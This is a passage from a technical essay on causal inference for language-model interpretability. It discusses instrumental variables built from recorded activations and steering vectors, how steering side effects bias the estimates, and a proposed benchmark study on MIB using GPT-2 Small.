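The case for instruments is stronger when the analyst cannot edit the model. An outside auditor might receive recorded activations without the weights, or a company might have kept logs from a model it no longer runs. No survey appears to count such analysts, but they are probably rare, because recording activations requires running the weights, and anyone who can do that can usually edit the activations too. In the two common kinds of access that Venkatesh and Kurapath describe, researchers either see only inputs and outputs or can both observe and change the activations at a layer. Most steering research uses the second kind.

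Ordinary logs seldom contain a good instrument. They usually contain only one of the candidates discussed earlier, sampled tokens, for which exclusion is doubtful. They include a randomised prompt edit only if the operator was testing different wordings and recorded which one each user received.

Analysts might also try to construct an instrument from the logs. In *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations*, Dean, Fields and colleagues (2026) train a network called ZNet to split recorded variables into a confounding part and an instrumental part. The training enforces measurable conditions that correspond to relevance and exclusion. Dean and colleagues urge caution, and as explained earlier, no condition measured in a language model's recordings can establish exclusion.

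A simpler solution is to ask whoever runs the model to record gradients as well. The gradient of one output at one layer has as many numbers as the activation, so this would roughly double the size of the log. The analyst could then calculate the effect of a small edit in any direction without the weights.

### Steering as an encouragement

A researcher can also steer one part of the model and measure a feature elsewhere, a middle option between editing the feature directly and editing the prompt. Economists call this kind of instrument an encouragement, because it pushes people towards a treatment without determining what they receive. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues note in *Adaptive Instrument Design for Indirect Experiments* (2023) that the precision of such experiments depends on how strongly people respond to the encouragement.

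Suppose a researcher adds a vector at layer 5 on a randomly chosen half of 10,000 prompts, and records formal tone at layer 10. Steering raises A by 0.4 and Y by 0.2 on average. With the subscript 1 for steered runs and 0 for the rest,

estimate = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀)/(Ā₁ − Ā₀) = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5

Randomisation ensures independence, and the first stage is strong, with an expected F of about 400. If the researcher instead steered along d at layer 10 itself, A would rise by exactly the amount added, and the ratio would be the ordinary steering effect.

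As with a prompt edit, the ratio gives more weight to prompts where steering moves formal tone further.

Steering does not always move the intended feature. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) describes steering two models with vectors for 53 concepts and measuring each concept in the completions. In the larger model, 48 concepts moved in the intended direction, but only 36 did in the smaller one. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* reports that some features rose steadily as steering grew stronger, one stayed flat and then jumped, and another barely responded. Light steering would be a weak instrument for a feature that stays flat and then jumps.

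Side effects are the larger problem. Suppose the same vector raises deference by 0.1, and a unit of deference raises Y by 0.6 without changing formal tone. Y then rises by 0.26 instead of 0.2, and the estimate is 0.26/0.4 = 0.65. A larger dose increases the error if formal tone stops rising while deference keeps rising. With tone still up by 0.4 and deference up by 0.3, the estimate would be 0.38/0.4 = 0.95.

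Some side effects are almost unavoidable because features overlap, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also argues. Researchers do not always look for them. For example, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a comparison of steering methods that scored fluency, instruction following and the presence of the target concept, but not effects on other concepts.

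A researcher could measure the side effects by steering at layer 5 while holding A at its original value at layer 10, but anyone who can do that can also steer A directly.

Steering is therefore most useful as an instrument when no one can set the treatment directly, such as when the treatment is the formality of a finished letter and the outcome is its effect on the reader. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* addresses this kind of problem by adjusting for other properties of the text instead of using an instrument. It bounds the resulting bias by 2Lδ, where δ limits how much those properties still differ between the groups after adjustment and L limits how strongly the outcome responds to them.

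*OpenCollab* (2026) applies the instrumental-variable ratio to teams of language-model agents. Researchers can assign a task to a team, but they can't ensure that the agents work together as intended. The ratio divides the effect of assignment by the share of runs that follow the intended structure. This gives the effect among those runs only if assignment makes no difference, on average, in the others. *OpenCollab* suggests using paired runs to check this condition.

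### A study that would test the method

Researchers could settle by experiment whether instruments work on recorded activations. Robert LaLonde ran a similar test in economics in 1986, using a randomised trial that had already measured how a job-training programme affected earnings. He replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys and checked whether standard statistical methods gave the same answer. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, describe his conclusion as sharply negative. Drawing on nearly four decades of further research, they conclude that such methods sometimes succeed and that researchers now have better tools for judging when.

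Other researchers have since made such comparisons on a larger scale. *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (2020) evaluates seven methods on 37 data sets, some of which it builds by turning randomised trials into observational data. Language models suit this approach because researchers can measure the true effects by steering.

The best existing benchmark to host the study is probably *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It includes 40,000 examples of the task with two names and about 75,000 arithmetic questions, each with a fixed alternative version. A private test set would help keep the answers hidden. The benchmark also has a model trained to contain a known circuit. It currently scores how well a method locates a mechanism, so the study would need a new score for the size of an effect. The study would also need new prompt edits, because many of the alternative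 versions change the correct answer. Those versions would be strong instruments but poor ones, since they alter much more than one feature.

GPT-2 Small would be a good first model. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found SAE features in it that respond selectively to particular names. Ablating one of these features reduced the model's preference for the correct name by about 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. The more selective features tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56). Ordinary regression might easily overestimate their effects, which makes them a hard test.

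The study could proceed as follows:

1. One team chooses several hundred features, including some with no effect. It measures each effect with gradients and small steering edits, and keeps the results secret.
2. The same team records runs with three kinds of instrument: random steering along the feature's own direction, which is valid by construction; random steering that also moves a second feature by a known amount; and ordinary prompt edits.
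3. To vary the instruments' strength, the team replaces a share of the recorded assignments with fresh coin flips. If a fraction q of the records stays correct, the first stage and the reduced form both shrink by the factor q, so their ratio doesn't change. An instrument with an expected F of 401 would have one of about 101 at q = 0.5 and about 5 at q = 0.1.
4. A second team receives only the assignments, activations and outputs. It estimates every effect with OLS, with and without controls, and with two-stage least squares, and calculates Anderson–Rubin sets.
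5. Both teams compare the estimates with the hidden effects, weighting each prompt by how far the instrument moved the feature. They report the typical error, how often the sign is right, how often the 95 per cent sets contain the true effect, and how wide those sets are.

The teams should agree in advance what counts as failure. With the valid instruments, the Anderson–Rubin sets should contain the true effect about 95 per cent of the time, however weak the instrument. If fewer than about 93 per cent of 400 independent sets contained it, the cause would probably be something other than chance, such as strong curvature or an error in the analysis.

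Beating OLS is too low a standard for prompt edits, because guessing zero for every feature would easily beat regression slopes as inflated as those Guo and colleagues found. The method fails if its typical error is no smaller than that of guessing zero, or if its confidence sets miss the true effects more often as the number of prompts grows, which is the sign of a direct effect. It also fails in practice if the sets contain the true effects only because they are too wide to distinguish large effects from zero. If random steering passed and prompt edits failed, the likely cause would be a violation of the exclusion restriction rather than the weak-instrument statistics.
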